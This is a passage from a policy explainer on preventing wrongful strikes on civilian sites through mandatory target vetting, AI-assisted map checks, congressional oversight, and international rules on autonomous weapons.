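| Automatic checks for civilian use | Flagged the playground and the school's website | False alarms, which busy officers may ignore | Months |

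Linking the databases would have dealt with the original mistake, but the replacement system is so late that it would be unwise to wait for it before adding other checks.

Mandatory vetting could start much sooner and need not delay a war for long. If checking one target takes two hours, 50 analysts working ten hours a day could check 1,000 targets in four days. A commander who could not wait could strike the targets that had already passed. The rule would have to require new evidence, since rechecking the same file might only have confirmed the label. It would also need an exception for targets such as mobile launchers, which might move before the check was finished.

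Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser, wants AI to do more of this work. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 fixed targets have become civilian buildings, and that software comparing the list with public maps and recent images catches 8 of them. If it also wrongly flags about 5 percent of the other 990, officers would have about 58 warnings to examine. If each warning took an hour, 20 people could finish in about three hours. The software would still miss two of the civilian buildings, so it would work better alongside vetting than in place of it.

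Restored staff could find out things that a map check cannot show, such as when a school day starts or how many families live beside a naval base. After a strike, they could also investigate what went wrong.

All these measures work only if commanders cannot easily ignore them. American doctrine treated vetting as optional, so the commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings may have broken no specific rule. Congress could make vetting compulsory for fixed targets and require the Pentagon to report each exception to the armed services committees. Lawmakers would at least know how often commanders skipped the check.

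### Would rivals obey the rules?

The usual objection to rules on military AI is that law-abiding countries would follow them while their enemies would not. This is a serious problem for rules on autonomous weapons. If only one side's drones must wait for an operator's approval, that side may lose the fight, or lose its drones to jamming. Cheating would also be hard to detect, because the two kinds of drone could differ only in a software setting. Investigators identified the software in Zaporizhzhia partly because Russia had left it unencrypted, and a country trying to hide a violation would presumably be more careful.

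The objection is much weaker against a rule for vetting fixed targets. The US gained no military advantage from hitting a school, and it used up missiles that were in short supply. Hitting the wrong targets doesn't become more useful to the US if Iran refuses to check its own. A vetting rule could slow strikes or reduce surprise, but a country planning a bombing campaign can do most of the checking before the first strike.

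The best argument for international rules is that American safeguards bind only Americans. A vetting law passed by Congress would not have protected anyone from the drone in Zaporizhzhia or changed what Israeli officers had to check before approving a name on Lavender's list.

States that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention, where Russia and the US would have no veto. Governments agreed to ban antipersonnel landmines this way in 1997. The US, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined, but the ban still made landmines harder to buy and more embarrassing to use. The effect might be weaker for autonomous weapons, because armies value them more and can build them from commercial parts. In 2025, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine ban because they feared Russia, which had never joined.
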